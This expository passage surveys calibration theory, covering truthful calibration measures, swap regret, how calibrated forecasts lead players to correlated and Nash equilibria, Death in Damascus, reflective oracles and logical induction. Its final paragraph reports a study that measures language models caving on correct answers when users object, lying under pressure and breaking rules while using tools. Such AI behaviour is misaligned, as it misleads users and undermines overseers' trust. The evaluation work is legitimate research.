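They therefore looked for a measure that goes to zero for calibrated forecasters, stays above zero for miscalibrated ones, and gives the best expected score to the true probabilities. The Brier score fails the first requirement, since an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses always scores 0.25. Their measure requires the forecaster to submit all her forecasts before seeing any outcome. To compute it, they pick a boundary at random between 0 and 1, split the days into those with forecasts below it and the rest, and add up the errors $p_t - y_t$ in each group. They then square the two totals, add the squares, divide by $T^2$,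 and average over all boundaries.

The expected square of a group's total error is the square of the expected total error plus the variance. If the forecaster is honest, the expected total error is zero. If the outcomes are also independent, the variances of the two groups add up to the same number however she sorts the days, so she can't gain by moving days between groups. The ordinary squared calibration error divides each group's square by the size of the group, so she can reduce the error due to luck by using fewer groups.

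*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can exactly meet all three requirements when the forecaster sees each outcome before making her next forecast. Suppose that a fair coin decides the weather for $n$ days, and then it is certain to rain for another $n$. An honest forecaster says 50% for the first $n$ days and 100% after that. If the first $n$ days are all dry, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$, her record has $n$ dry days at 50%. If she keeps saying 50% instead, it rains on exactly half of the $2n$ days, so a measure that rewards calibrated records will score her better than if she had been honest.

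Such histories are so rare that the incentive to lie can be tiny. Haghtalab and colleagues select each day with probability one half, compute the smooth calibration error on the selected days, and average over all possible selections. The forecaster can't know which past errors will count, so she gains little by correcting them. An honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant times the lowest possible. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* gives a similar guarantee for independent outcomes, using a measure designed for people who act on the forecasts.

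Gokul and colleagues reduce the constant to a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. They subtract an allowance for luck from the smooth calibration error, treat a negative result as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. This makes the measure less sensitive. With an allowance of $T^{-1/4}$, one of the permitted choices, any smooth calibration error below about 3.2 percentage points counts as zero after a million rounds.

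### Checking a record

Anyone judging the record should first find out who saw each forecast before the outcome. If nobody who could affect the outcome saw the forecast, good calibration may come from knowledge or from hedging. If people acted on the forecast, their actions may also have made it come true.

The judge should try several ways of grouping the forecasts into bins, because opposite errors at 49.9% and 50.1% can cancel out in a wide bin. Anyone whose decision changes at a particular threshold should compare forecasts with observed frequencies separately on each side of it.

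Checking calibration in narrow bins takes a long record. After 100 forecasts of 70%, the frequency typically misses the true chance by about 4.6 percentage points, and telling a true chance of 70% from one of 65% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 340 forecasts at that value. Luck alone can also explain the error in a short record. If every forecast in the ten-day record had been the true probability, the expected calibration error would have been 0.19, almost twice the actual 0.10, so the record is no evidence of miscalibration. An error far below what luck should produce is a warning sign. In the example with blocks of three days, an honest forecaster has only an 8% chance of exactly 50 rainy days among her 100 coin tosses, while the hedger's record always balances.

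A Brier score has to be compared with another score, such as that of a rival who forecast the same events or someone who always announces the base rate. A score of 0.24 is about as good as possible when every day is close to a coin toss, but very poor when rainy and sunny days alternate. Foster and Vohra point out that proper scoring rules in general can rank two forecasters, but that to certify one forecaster alone, the judge would have to know the lowest achievable score in advance. If the forecasts influenced the outcomes, the forecaster with the better score may be the one who made events more predictable.

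## Acting on calibrated forecasts in repeated games

A calibrated record is useful to someone who has to act, even though it proves little about what the forecaster knows. Suppose a traveler loses 7 points on any day she carries an umbrella and 10 points on any day she gets caught in the rain without one. If the chance of rain is $p$, she loses $10p$ points on average by leaving the umbrella at home, so she should carry it whenever $p$ is at least 70%.

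Over 100 days, the forecast is an 80% chance of rain on 50 days, and it rains on 40 of them. The forecast is 60% on the other 50 days, and it rains on 30 of them. The traveler carries her umbrella only on the 80% days. A fixed remapping of her actions picks one replacement for "carry" and one for "leave" and uses them throughout. Each replacement can be either action, so she has four rules to compare.

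| Rule | Loss on 80% days | Loss on 60% days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the threshold | 350 | 300 | 650 |
| Always carry | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Always leave | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Do the opposite | 400 | 350 | 750 |

This works for any calibrated record. Suppose she carried the umbrella on $n$ days, and it rained on $m$ of them. Carrying it lost her $7n$ points, and leaving it at home would have lost her $10m$. Every forecast on those days was at least 70%, so if the forecasts were calibrated, $m$ is at least $0.7n$. Then $10m$ is at least $7n$, and she would have gained nothing by leaving the umbrella at home. The same argument with the inequalities reversed covers the days on which she left it.

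If the forecasts were not perfectly calibrated, a remapping could have saved her at most 10 points for each rainy day above or below the number forecast. Her average saving from any remapping is therefore at most $10K_T$ points a day, or 0.1 points if the calibration error $K_T$ is 0.01. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, call the largest such saving her *swap regret*.

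*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) points out that best replies to fully calibrated forecasts are optimal among all rules that turn a forecast into an action. For forecasts with weaker guarantees, it proposes more cautious choices that allow for every distribution of outcomes consistent with the forecast and the guarantee. A traveler with information beyond the forecast can do better than these rules. If rainy and dry days alternate and the forecast is always 50%, a traveler who best-replies to the forecast never carries her umbrella and loses 5 points a day on average, while one who has noticed the pattern loses 3.5.

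She could also learn to translate uncalibrated forecasts, for example by reading "80%" as 60%. But Foster and Hart note that her translation may be out of date when she next visits the city, because the frequency of rain after each forecast can keep changing.

These comparisons all use the recorded weather, so they assume that the outcomes would have been the same if she had acted differently. That assumption is safe for decisions about umbrellas, but it can fail if, for example, somebody predicted her choice and acted on the prediction.

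### Two players who forecast each other

Now suppose the outcome a player forecasts is another player's action. Anna and Ben share a lake, and each day they decide at the same time whether to fish lightly or heavily. Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben fishes lightly | Ben fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna fishes lightly** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Anna fishes heavily** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

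Imagine an umpire who picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both fish lightly, only Anna fishes heavily, or only Ben does. He tells each player only their own instruction. If Anna hears "lightly", Ben is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so she expects 4 points if she obeys and 3.5 if she doesn't. If she hears "heavily", she knows Ben will fish lightly, so she gets 7 points if she obeys and 6 if she doesn't. The same holds for Ben.

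An arrangement like this, in which nobody gains by disobeying as long as the others obey, is a *correlated equilibrium*. This one gives each player 5 points on average. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent. The lake game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, either Anna or Ben fishes heavily and the other fishes lightly. In the third, each fishes heavily with probability one third and gets 4.67 points on average.

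Foster and Vohra (1997) proved in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* that players can reach correlated equilibrium without an umpire. If each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and chooses a best reply to each round's forecast, the joint record of play (the fraction of rounds with each combination of actions) approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

The proof extends the umbrella argument to both players. Anna's best reply is to fish lightly whenever her forecast that Ben will fish heavily is at least one third. So in the rounds when she fished lightly, all her forecasts were at least one third. Because they were calibrated, Ben fished heavily in at least about a third of those rounds, and fishing lightly was a best reply to what he did in them. The same reasoning applies to her other action and to both of Ben's. If an umpire picked a past round at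 random and told each player only his or her own action in it, neither would want to change that action.

For example, play could repeat the following three rounds forever. Each forecast is the probability that the other player will fish heavily.

| Round | Anna's forecast | Anna fishes | Ben's forecast | Ben fishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | lightly | 50% | lightly |
| 2 | 0% | heavily | 50% | lightly |
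| 3 | 50% | lightly | 0% | heavily |

Both players are calibrated and choose best replies, and their record matches the umpire's arrangement exactly. Neither has noticed the cycle. If Anna did, she would fish heavily in the first round as well.

Foster and Vohra use forecasts of this kind to show that in almost every game, calibrated players can end up at any correlated equilibrium. The exceptions involve ties between actions. Each player must also make the same choice whenever two actions are equally good. To see why, suppose that both players in matching pennies forecast a 50% chance of heads every time, and both play tails in odd rounds and heads in even rounds. Their forecasts are calibrated, but the player who wants the coins to differ loses every round and would have won every round by playing the opposite side.

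Players who play best replies to uncalibrated forecasts may never reach correlated equilibrium. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player forecasts the other's actions with the past-frequency rule, which is not always calibrated. Fictitious play leads to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which it doesn't. Each player names 1, 2 or 3. The first player gets a point if the numbers match, and the second gets a point if his number is the next one up (with 1 following 3). Fictitious play cycles through the six combinations in which somebody scores, staying longer at each one every time, so the frequencies of play never converge. One correlated equilibrium gives these six combinations equal probability and each player an average of half a point per round, compared with a third in the Nash equilibrium. Foster and Vohra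 point out that calibrated players can reach this correlated equilibrium.

The theorem requires little of the players, since each can choose her own randomized procedure and keep her forecasts to herself. Foster and Vohra also connect it to Dawid's theorem. Bayesian players with the same initial beliefs are certain that everyone's forecasts will be calibrated, so they should expect to reach correlated equilibrium.

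### Shared forecasts and Nash equilibrium

Foster and Hart, building on a 2004 result by Kakade and Foster, obtain Nash equilibrium by giving all players the same forecast of how likely each player is to choose each action. The forecasting procedure is deterministic, so each player can run it separately and get the same forecast. It remains smoothly calibrated even though the forecast is fully leaked, meaning that every player knows it before acting.

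Each player's reply must also change gradually with the forecast. At the lake, Anna always fishes heavily if the forecast for Ben is 30% or less and never does if it is 40% or more. Between 30% and 40%, her probability of fishing heavily falls linearly from 1 to 0. This earns her at most one thirtieth of a point less than an exact best reply would. Ben does the same with the forecast for Anna.

Let $c_t$ be the shared forecast in round $t$, and let $x_t$ be the *mixed play* (the probabilities with which the players choose their actions). The function $\beta$ maps forecasts to replies, so $x_t = \beta(c_t)$. The proof has three steps.

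1. **Forecasts match mixed play.** Smooth calibration keeps the forecasts close to the actions once nearby forecasts are pooled. By the law of large numbers, the pooled actions are also close to the probabilities from which the players drew them. The forecasts are therefore smoothly calibrated for the mixed play too.
2. **Play is a function of the forecast.** Since $\beta$ has no jumps, the players together behave like a public with a fixed, continuous response function. As with such a public, smooth calibration makes almost all forecasts nearly self-consistent, so in almost all rounds $c_t$ is close to $\beta(c_t)$, which is $x_t$.
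3. **Play nearly replies to itself.** Applying $\beta$ to both $c_t$ and $x_t$ shows that $\beta(c_t)$ is close to $\beta(x_t)$. But $\beta(c_t)$ is $x_t$, so the players are almost choosing their replies to what they are actually doing, which makes $x_t$ an approximate Nash equilibrium.

For any $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable settings ensure with probability one that, in the long run, the players play an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of rounds. This guarantee applies to individual rounds, whereas correlated equilibrium described only the average over many rounds.

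At the lake, only three shared forecasts are self-consistent: Anna alone fishes heavily, Ben alone does, or each does so with probability 36.4%. The last is close to the exact Nash probability of one third and differs from it because the replies are gradual. The three-round cycle can't continue under a shared forecast, because if the forecast for both were 50%, both would fish lightly and the forecast would be wrong.

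The cycle also shows why separate forecasts aren't enough. Anna's forecast was 50% in both the first and third rounds, but Ben fished lightly in one and heavily in the other because his own forecast had changed. The second step fails because his play was not a function of her forecast.

Each player needs to know only her own payoffs, but the players must either agree on a forecasting procedure before they start or rely on something like a central statistics office to publish the forecasts. Foster and Hart relate this to a general pattern in game dynamics, where coordination enters either through the equilibrium itself, as with an umpire, or through the process that leads to it.

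### Time, selection and other players

Calibrated learning can be slow. At the lake, a player's swap regret is at most three times her calibration error, because she loses at most 0.03 points for each percentage point of forecasting error. Under Hart's bound, Anna needs a million rounds to guarantee an expected regret of at most 0.03 points per round.

The route to Nash equilibrium can be much slower. Suppose two players have two actions each, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and it is enough that in 70% of rounds neither player could gain more than 0.3 points by switching. Foster and Hart give settings that work for every such game. If the unspecified constant in those settings is 1, their procedure pools only forecasts within about $5 \times 10^{-16}$ of each other, and it would need an enormous number of rounds to collect enough forecasts that close together. These settings cover the worst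 case, and the lake example needs much less precision. But Foster and Hart also describe a cruder process with the same long-run result. The players go through an agreed list of possible plays, each signals whether the current one is acceptable, and they stop at the first one that everybody accepts. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that real players find Nash equilibrium by forecasting.

Calibration also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Anna may end up with 7 points a round or 2, and her forecasts will be calibrated either way.

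Ben may also have reasons not to follow the procedure. If he always fishes heavily, Anna's forecasts approach 100% and she fishes lightly, so he gets 7 points a round and she gets 2. She has no swap regret, because fishing heavily as well would have given her nothing.

Or suppose Ben copies whatever Anna did the day before. If she forecasts him perfectly and chooses her best reply each day, she alternates between fishing heavily while he fishes lightly and fishing lightly while he fishes heavily. She gets 7 and 2 points in turn, or 4.5 on average, and no remapping would have raised that average given Ben's recorded actions. But if she had fished lightly every day, so would he, and she would have averaged 6. The assumption behind the umbrella argument fails here because Anna's action each day changes what Ben does the next day.

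Players who look ahead must consider such effects. Babichenko (2026), in *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, analyzes games in which players' actions also change what their opponents learn, and calculates the value to a player of shifting an opponent's beliefs. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), the players forecast an opponent's strategy for the whole repeated game, which could include a rule like Ben's. If their forecasts of future play become accurate and their plans approach best replies, they come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. For the forecasts to become accurate, the players' initial beliefs must give some weight to their opponents' actual strategies, a condition that calibration does not require, although it guarantees less.

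### One forecast for many users

People who use the same public forecast usually have different probability thresholds for acting. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) proves that if forecasts are calibrated, every farmer does at least as well on average with probabilities as with yes/no predictions. If the forecast is a 40% chance of rain, a farmer with a threshold of 20% should act and one with a threshold of 70% should wait, but a forecast of "no rain" would mislead the first. In this setting, the farmers' actions don't affect the monsoon's arrival.

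Users don't need full calibration to have low swap regret. The traveler's swap regret depends only on the total error above her threshold and the total error below it. Roth and Shi therefore keep the total error small over every interval of forecasts instead of at every single value. For yes/no events, this reduces cumulative swap regret to order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, which ordinary calibration can't achieve. The guarantee holds for all users at once, and the forecaster doesn't need to know their payoffs.

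When the forecast covers two quantities, such as the travel times on two roads, the forecasts that lead a user to the same action form a polygon. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, cut these polygons into triangles and keep the total error small on every possible triangle. A user with $k$ actions needs only about $k$ triangles, which gives a cumulative regret of order $\sqrt{kT\ln T}$. With four actions, a million rounds, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a constant of 1, this is about 0.007 per round, compared with 0.084 for the best earlier bound. Even a user who knows her own payoffs and runs her own learning algorithm could hardly do better. But computing each forecast takes time polynomial in $T^8$, which is itself $10^{48}$ after a million rounds.

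In both papers, outcomes may react to past forecasts but not to the one drawn today. Rivkin and colleagues give the example of a commuter who looks back at all the days she took one route and finds that another would have been no faster. She hardly affects the traffic if she alone follows the forecast, but if most drivers follow it, today's forecast changes today's traffic and the guarantee no longer applies. No forecaster could restore it for every user, since under the 50% rule a traveler with a threshold of 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

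Outcomes can also become more erratic when many people use the same forecast. *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (2025) discusses the Minority game, in which people decide whether to go to a bar after seeing only whether it was crowded on recent days. When they look back only a few days, attendance swings more than it would by chance, because many of them use the same predictor. Gradual replies would dampen these swings, since people who see the same forecast would no longer all go or all stay home.

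*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) develops measures that limit how much miscalibrated forecasts can harm any user. An inspector can estimate these measures from a sample of forecasts and outcomes. But a forecaster can pass such a check and still serve her own interests. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) studies how a forecaster can choose, from the predictors calibrated for users' decisions, one that is nearly best for her.

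Suppose an umbrella seller always knows whether it will rain the next day, and it rains on 50 days out of 100. If the seller announces 100% before rainy days and 0% before dry ones, the traveler carries an umbrella on 50 days and loses 350 points. The seller could instead announce 70.4% for all the rainy days and 21 of the dry ones, and 0% for the rest. The forecasts would still be calibrated, but the traveler would carry an umbrella on 71 days and lose 497 points, only 3 fewer than by hearing no forecasts and never carrying one.

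## Forecasting one's own action while deciding

In a repeated game, each player forecasts what somebody else will do. An agent may also need to forecast her own action, because the value of her options can depend on what others expect her to do. Philosophers study this with a story called Death in Damascus. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a version in which an agent meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her the next day. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death will wait in the city he predicts she will choose.

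Let $p$ be her forecast that she will flee. Suppose for now that she doesn't mind the journey and that Death is never wrong. She must then also give a chance of $p$ to Death waiting in Aleppo, so she expects to survive with probability $1-p$ if she flees and $p$ if she stays. Fleeing looks better when $p$ is below 50%, and staying looks better when it is above. If she stays when the two are equal, she flees exactly when her forecast is below 50%, which is the rule that defeats every fixed forecaster.

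The jump moves slightly if the journey has a downside and Death can be wrong. Suppose survival is worth 20 units, the journey subtracts 1, and Death is right 99% of the time.

| Forecast of fleeing | Chance that Death is in Aleppo | Value of fleeing | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 20.6% | 14.9 | 4.1 |
| 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 79.4% | 3.1 | 15.9 |
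| 100% | 99% | −0.8 | 19.8 |

This way of reasoning belongs to causal decision theory, which compares actions by what they cause and treats Death's location as already settled. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper called the theory "unstable" in this case. *Functional Decision Theory* objects that such an agent reasons as if Death could predict everything she does except her final decision.

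Evidential decision theory treats each action as evidence of where Death is. Whichever city the agent chooses, she has a 99% chance of finding him there, so she stays and saves the cost of the journey. Her choice doesn't depend on her forecast, and a forecast of 0% that she will travel is self-consistent. The instability therefore affects only agents whose preferences change with their forecasts.

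### A forecast that the decider can see

An agent who uses a forecast of her own action to decide knows the forecast before she acts, so it is leaked. Foster and Vohra, and later Foster and Hart, proved their theorems for someone who forecasts another party's action. Applying them to an agent who forecasts her own action is an inference, but a safe one, because the proofs don't depend on who chooses the outcome. Calibration also needs a record, so suppose a milder Death comes every day and, if he finds her, fines her instead of killing her.

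Hidden randomization, the ordinary way to achieve calibration, fails here because she sees the forecast she draws before she acts. If she draws a 40% chance of fleeing, she flees, and if she draws 60%, she stays. Her calibration error is then at least 0.5, as it is with any nature that sees the draw.

Smooth calibration is still possible, because Foster and Hart's deterministic procedure works even against someone who knows the forecast. If the bins are centered on 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and she chooses the lowest forecast whenever several would work, her first ten days go as follows.

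| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of fleeing (%) | 100 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 40 | 46.9 | 75 | 57.6 | 48.3 | 57.6 |
| Action | stays | flees | flees | stays | flees | flees | stays | stays | flees | stays |

By day 1,000 her forecasts stay within about one percentage point of 50%. She flees when the forecast is below 50%, which is about half the time, and stays otherwise. Her record looks excellent once she pools nearby forecasts.

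It does her little good, because her procedure is deterministic and Death can run it himself to find her every day. A forecast near 50% wrongly suggests that she will escape about half the time. The traveler with a sharp threshold has the same problem and gets wet every time it rains.

### Acting on a mixture

When the forecast gives the agent a 47.4% chance of fleeing to Aleppo, fleeing and staying are equally good. She could then make the forecast correct by tossing a coin weighted to send her there 47.4% of the time. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) reports that James Joyce's and Frank Arntzenius's versions of causal decision theory recommend this mixture, and gives the same figure of 0.474. In Joyce's account, she reaches it by deliberating gradually. Her confidence that she will flee rises while fleeing looks better and falls while staying looks better, until the two options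 are equally good.

The coin also restores ordinary calibration, although the forecast is still leaked. If she announces 47.4% and tosses the coin every day, her forecast differs from the observed frequency only by chance, by about 1.3 percentage points on average after 1,000 days. An opponent following the 50% rule would refute the forecast at the point where the response jumps, but an agent who is indifferent at that point has no reason to refute her own forecast.

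But she has no positive reason to toss this particular coin either, since at 47.4% every mixture has the same value. She may also be unable to choose a mixture. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* explains that in the models of deliberation by Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger, she can choose only one city or the other, so an agent who stops at 47.4% is undecided.

If Death can foresee how the coin will land, then as soon as she sees it land on Aleppo she will prefer Damascus and start deliberating again. If he can't foresee it, he will be right only about half the time, and the 99% accuracy used to calculate the mixture is wrong. A mixture is a stable solution only against a predictor who knows the odds but can't foresee the result.

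*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) presents a mathematical model in which this condition holds. It starts with a game of matching pennies between two computer programs that can read each other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its move, both run forever. If either could predict the other perfectly, it would change its own move, which would make the other's prediction wrong.

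The proposed solution is an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*, which any program can query about any other program, including programs that query the same oracle. A question consists of a program and a critical probability, such as "Does this program return 1 with a probability above 50%?" The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above the critical one and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds.

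A program can ask this question about itself and then do the opposite, returning 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always return 0 if the oracle always said yes, and always return 1 if it always said no. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 50%, the critical probability at which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. If the critical probability were 80%, the oracle would have to say yes 20% of the time.

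Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently. An agent with two options can then ask the oracle about a program that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{u(1) - u(0)}{2},$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are the expected utilities of her two options, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above 50% exactly when option 1 is better, so she takes option 1 if the oracle says yes. If the options are equally good, the oracle's random answer decides for her.

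Several agents who use the same oracle in this way play a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Death is also such an agent and wants only to be in the same city as her. With the payoffs above, she flees with probability 50%, Death goes to Aleppo with probability 47.5%, and she escapes half the time. The oracle's answers are independent, so Death can learn how likely she is to flee but not which answer she will get.

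The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't single out one equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. An ordinary program also can't answer every question the oracle can. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to avoid the regress of players reasoning about each other's reasoning in games with many moves. "Limit-computable" means that a program can approximate an answer by repeated guesses that eventually settle, although nobody may know when they have settled.

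### Having no forecast of one's own options

Some philosophers think the agent goes wrong earlier, by forecasting her own choice at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that someone choosing among options can't assign them probabilities, a view summed up in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, distinguishes a strong version, on which the agent assigns no probabilities to her options, from a weak one, on which she only avoids 0% and 100%. Most defenders apply the thesis only to the present choice, so the agent may still forecast what she will do next year or what other people will do.

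The main argument for the strong version is about betting. Many theorists define a person's probability for an event by the price at which she would buy or sell a bet on it. If she thinks 45 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar, her probability is 45%. Spohn argued that no such price exists for bets on which of her own options she will choose.

Suppose an agent values option A at 10 units and option B at 15, and is sure she will take the better one. She is offered a bet that costs 90 and pays 100 if she chooses A. The net gain of 10 raises the value of A to 20, so she buys the bet, chooses A and wins. She turns down another bet on A, which costs 1 and pays 5, because its net gain of 4 would raise A only to 14, and she would still choose B and lose the bet. She has accepted a bet that normally requires a probability of at least 90% and refused one that requires only 20%. Her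 decisions depend on the net gain, so we can't infer from them how likely she thought A was.

Rabinowicz replies that offering a bet changes the event it is about, much as a public forecast can change people's behavior. Failing to measure the original probability this way doesn't show that there was none. He concludes that "the connection between probabilities and betting rates is not as tight" as it first seems. Joyce likewise says that such probabilities are only difficult to measure. This seems right. A friend who keeps quiet can think it 70% likely that the agent will choose A, and the betting argument doesn't show that the agent couldn't have thought the same before anyone offered her a bet.

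Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, accept this reply but point out that it gives up Frank Ramsey's definition of degrees of belief. Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability in 1926, defined them by the bets a person would accept. On that definition the thesis is true, because a bet on "I will choose A" is just an extra prize for choosing A. Anyone who thinks she has a probability for A while deciding must mean something else by "probability".

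Defenders of the thesis also ask what purpose such probabilities could serve. An agent who reasons "I will probably do this, so I should" is making a mistake. Joyce agrees, but thinks the agent avoids this mistake as long as she doesn't use the probability of an act to calculate the act's value. In Death in Damascus, however, she does use it, because she needs it to work out where Death is.

Joyce uses these probabilities to explain how decisions come about. He thinks of a decision partly as a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. If an agent's being sure that she will decide on A makes her decide on A, she can believe it without prior evidence, because the belief itself provides the evidence. In the notation for public forecasts, $f(p) = p$, so every forecast is self-consistent. Her preferences then determine which forecast she ends up with. In Death in Damascus, they keep moving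 her away from certainty, so the only forecast she can settle on is 47.4%.

Joyce also holds that an agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do while she deliberates. If she has fled 30 of the last 100 times, she needn't start from a forecast of 30%. An outside forecaster who ignored this record would be careless. But if the agent decides to flee and always does what she decides, her forecast of 100% will be perfectly calibrated, whatever she did before.

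Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Ramsey nearly agree on this point. Both think that an agent makes it true that she will do A instead of discovering it. Joyce calls her growing intention a belief and Ramsey does not, which Liu and Price regard as largely a difference in terminology. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction and suggests many other uses for probabilities of one's own options. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi defends the thesis against Rabinowicz but thinks the weak version, as Rabinowicz states it, is false. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a different limit, on outside observers, and suggests that none of them can always predict a free agent, even with full information about her and even if she never randomizes.

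For the agent in Damascus, having no forecast creates a new problem. To compare her options causally she needs the chance that Death is in Aleppo, which she calculated as

$$0.99\,p + 0.01\,(1-p).$$

Without $p$, she needs some other way to estimate it.

She may also have a forecast without noticing. Rabinowicz shows that four conditional probabilities can determine it. Suppose she thinks that Death will be in Aleppo with probability 99% if she flees and 1% if she stays. Suppose she also thinks that she will flee with probability 99% if Death is in Aleppo and 1% if he is in Damascus. Writing $a$ for the chance that Death is in Aleppo,

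$$a = 0.01 + 0.98p, \qquad p = 0.01 + 0.98a,$$

and the only solution is $p = a = 50\%$. To have no forecast, she must leave some of these conditional probabilities undefined as well.

Rabinowicz doubts that accepting the thesis would change decision theory or game theory much, but he sees a possible exception in Robert Aumann's 1987 argument for correlated equilibrium. That argument assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for every combination of actions, so each player also assigns probabilities to her own actions.

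### Hiding or blurring the forecast

It also seems odd for an agent to lose a forecast in the middle of a decision. Yesterday she may have had good evidence for a 70% probability that she would flee, and she still remembers it today. Rabinowicz suggests that defenders of the thesis could divide the mind into a part that forecasts and a part that chooses, with the forecast of the agent's own choice never reaching the part that chooses. Liu and Price put the forecaster outside her head, imagining a digital assistant that forecasts its owner's choices from restaurant reservations, purchases and "likes".

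If the assistant randomizes and keeps its forecast to itself, the forecast is no longer leaked. The assistant's owner is then an adaptive nature, and Foster and Vohra's guarantee of ordinary calibration applies again (this too is an inference). But she can't use the forecast. She still has to decide where Death is likely to be, and if she makes her own forecast to do so, the original problem returns.

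She can use most of the forecast if only its last digit is hidden from her, as in Dean Foster's randomized procedure. An agent who learns only that the forecast is "about 50%" can't flee when it is 49% and stay when it is 51%, so the forecasts remain calibrated in the ordinary sense, to within about a percentage point. If she always flees when she hears "about 50%", she will soon have fled too often for forecasts of 49% and 51%, and the forecasts will move up to a range where she stays. Foster and Hart note that this procedure is still smoothly calibrated even if she learns the last digit, because the two values are so close.

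Limited precision also lets *logical induction* handle sentences about its own forecasts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them daily. The probability of a sentence is its price in an imaginary market, where a share pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The prices must prevent any trading strategy that a computer can produce efficiently from earning unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

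The sentence "On day $n$, my price will be below 80 cents" refers to its own price. If that price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and the share was too cheap. If it is 90 cents, the sentence is false and the share is worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that with a new sentence of this kind each day, the price tends to 80 cents, or to $p$ for a general threshold $p$. The fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning to values near $p$, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it settles there.

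In one example, a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how confident you are that at 10 a.m. tomorrow your confidence in this very claim will be below 80%. If you become nearly sure of the claim, your confidence is too high for it to be true, but if you become doubtful, it looks true again. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show your confidence below that level.

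A trader who could react to the exact price would earn unlimited profits whatever the prices were. He would buy one share at any price below 80 cents, gaining more than 20 cents each time, and sell one at any price of 80 cents or more, gaining at least 80 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only strategies in which the number of shares changes continuously with the price.

Continuity is also what lets the algorithm find its prices. Let $T(v)$ be the number of shares that a trader wants at price $v$, with a negative number for sales. The algorithm looks for a price that this adjustment leaves unchanged:

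$$v \;\mapsto\; \max\bigl(0, \min(1,\; v + T(v))\bigr).$$

If $T$ is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a price that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At that price the trader either does nothing, buys at a dollar or sells at zero, so he can't make a profit. Suppose he buys one share at 79 cents or less, sells one at 81 cents or more, and changes steadily from buying to selling in between. Then the adjustment leaves only 80 cents unchanged. For the trader who switches abruptly at 80 cents, the adjustment raises every lower price to a dollar and cuts every other price to zero, so it leaves no price unchanged.

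The actual algorithm combines all the permitted traders into one and finds the price only approximately. The combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, so it can gain at most one dollar in total.

The theorem applies to Death in Damascus if the sentence is "I will flee on day $n$" and the algorithm's axioms imply that the agent flees exactly when the price is below 50 cents. The sentence's price then tends to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe the probabilities that a logical inductor assigns to such a sentence in advance, conditional on its future price. The probability is close to zero given that the price will be exactly 50 cents, but about one half given only that it will be extremely close to 50 cents.

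The agent could not hope for more than this from a forecast that she can see. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and their bounds on how fast the prices converge are too poor to be useful. The algorithm also makes no decisions, so it can forecast that she will flee about half the time without helping her choose.

### How well language models forecast their own behavior

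Researchers can ask a language model what it would do and compare its answer with what it does. Blandfort and Pawar did this in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), using nine sets of behavioral tests. One set measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, with separate results for each school or university subject. Others cover lying under pressure, bias and breaking rules while using tools. Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or medium-sized models, and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without a reasoning step.

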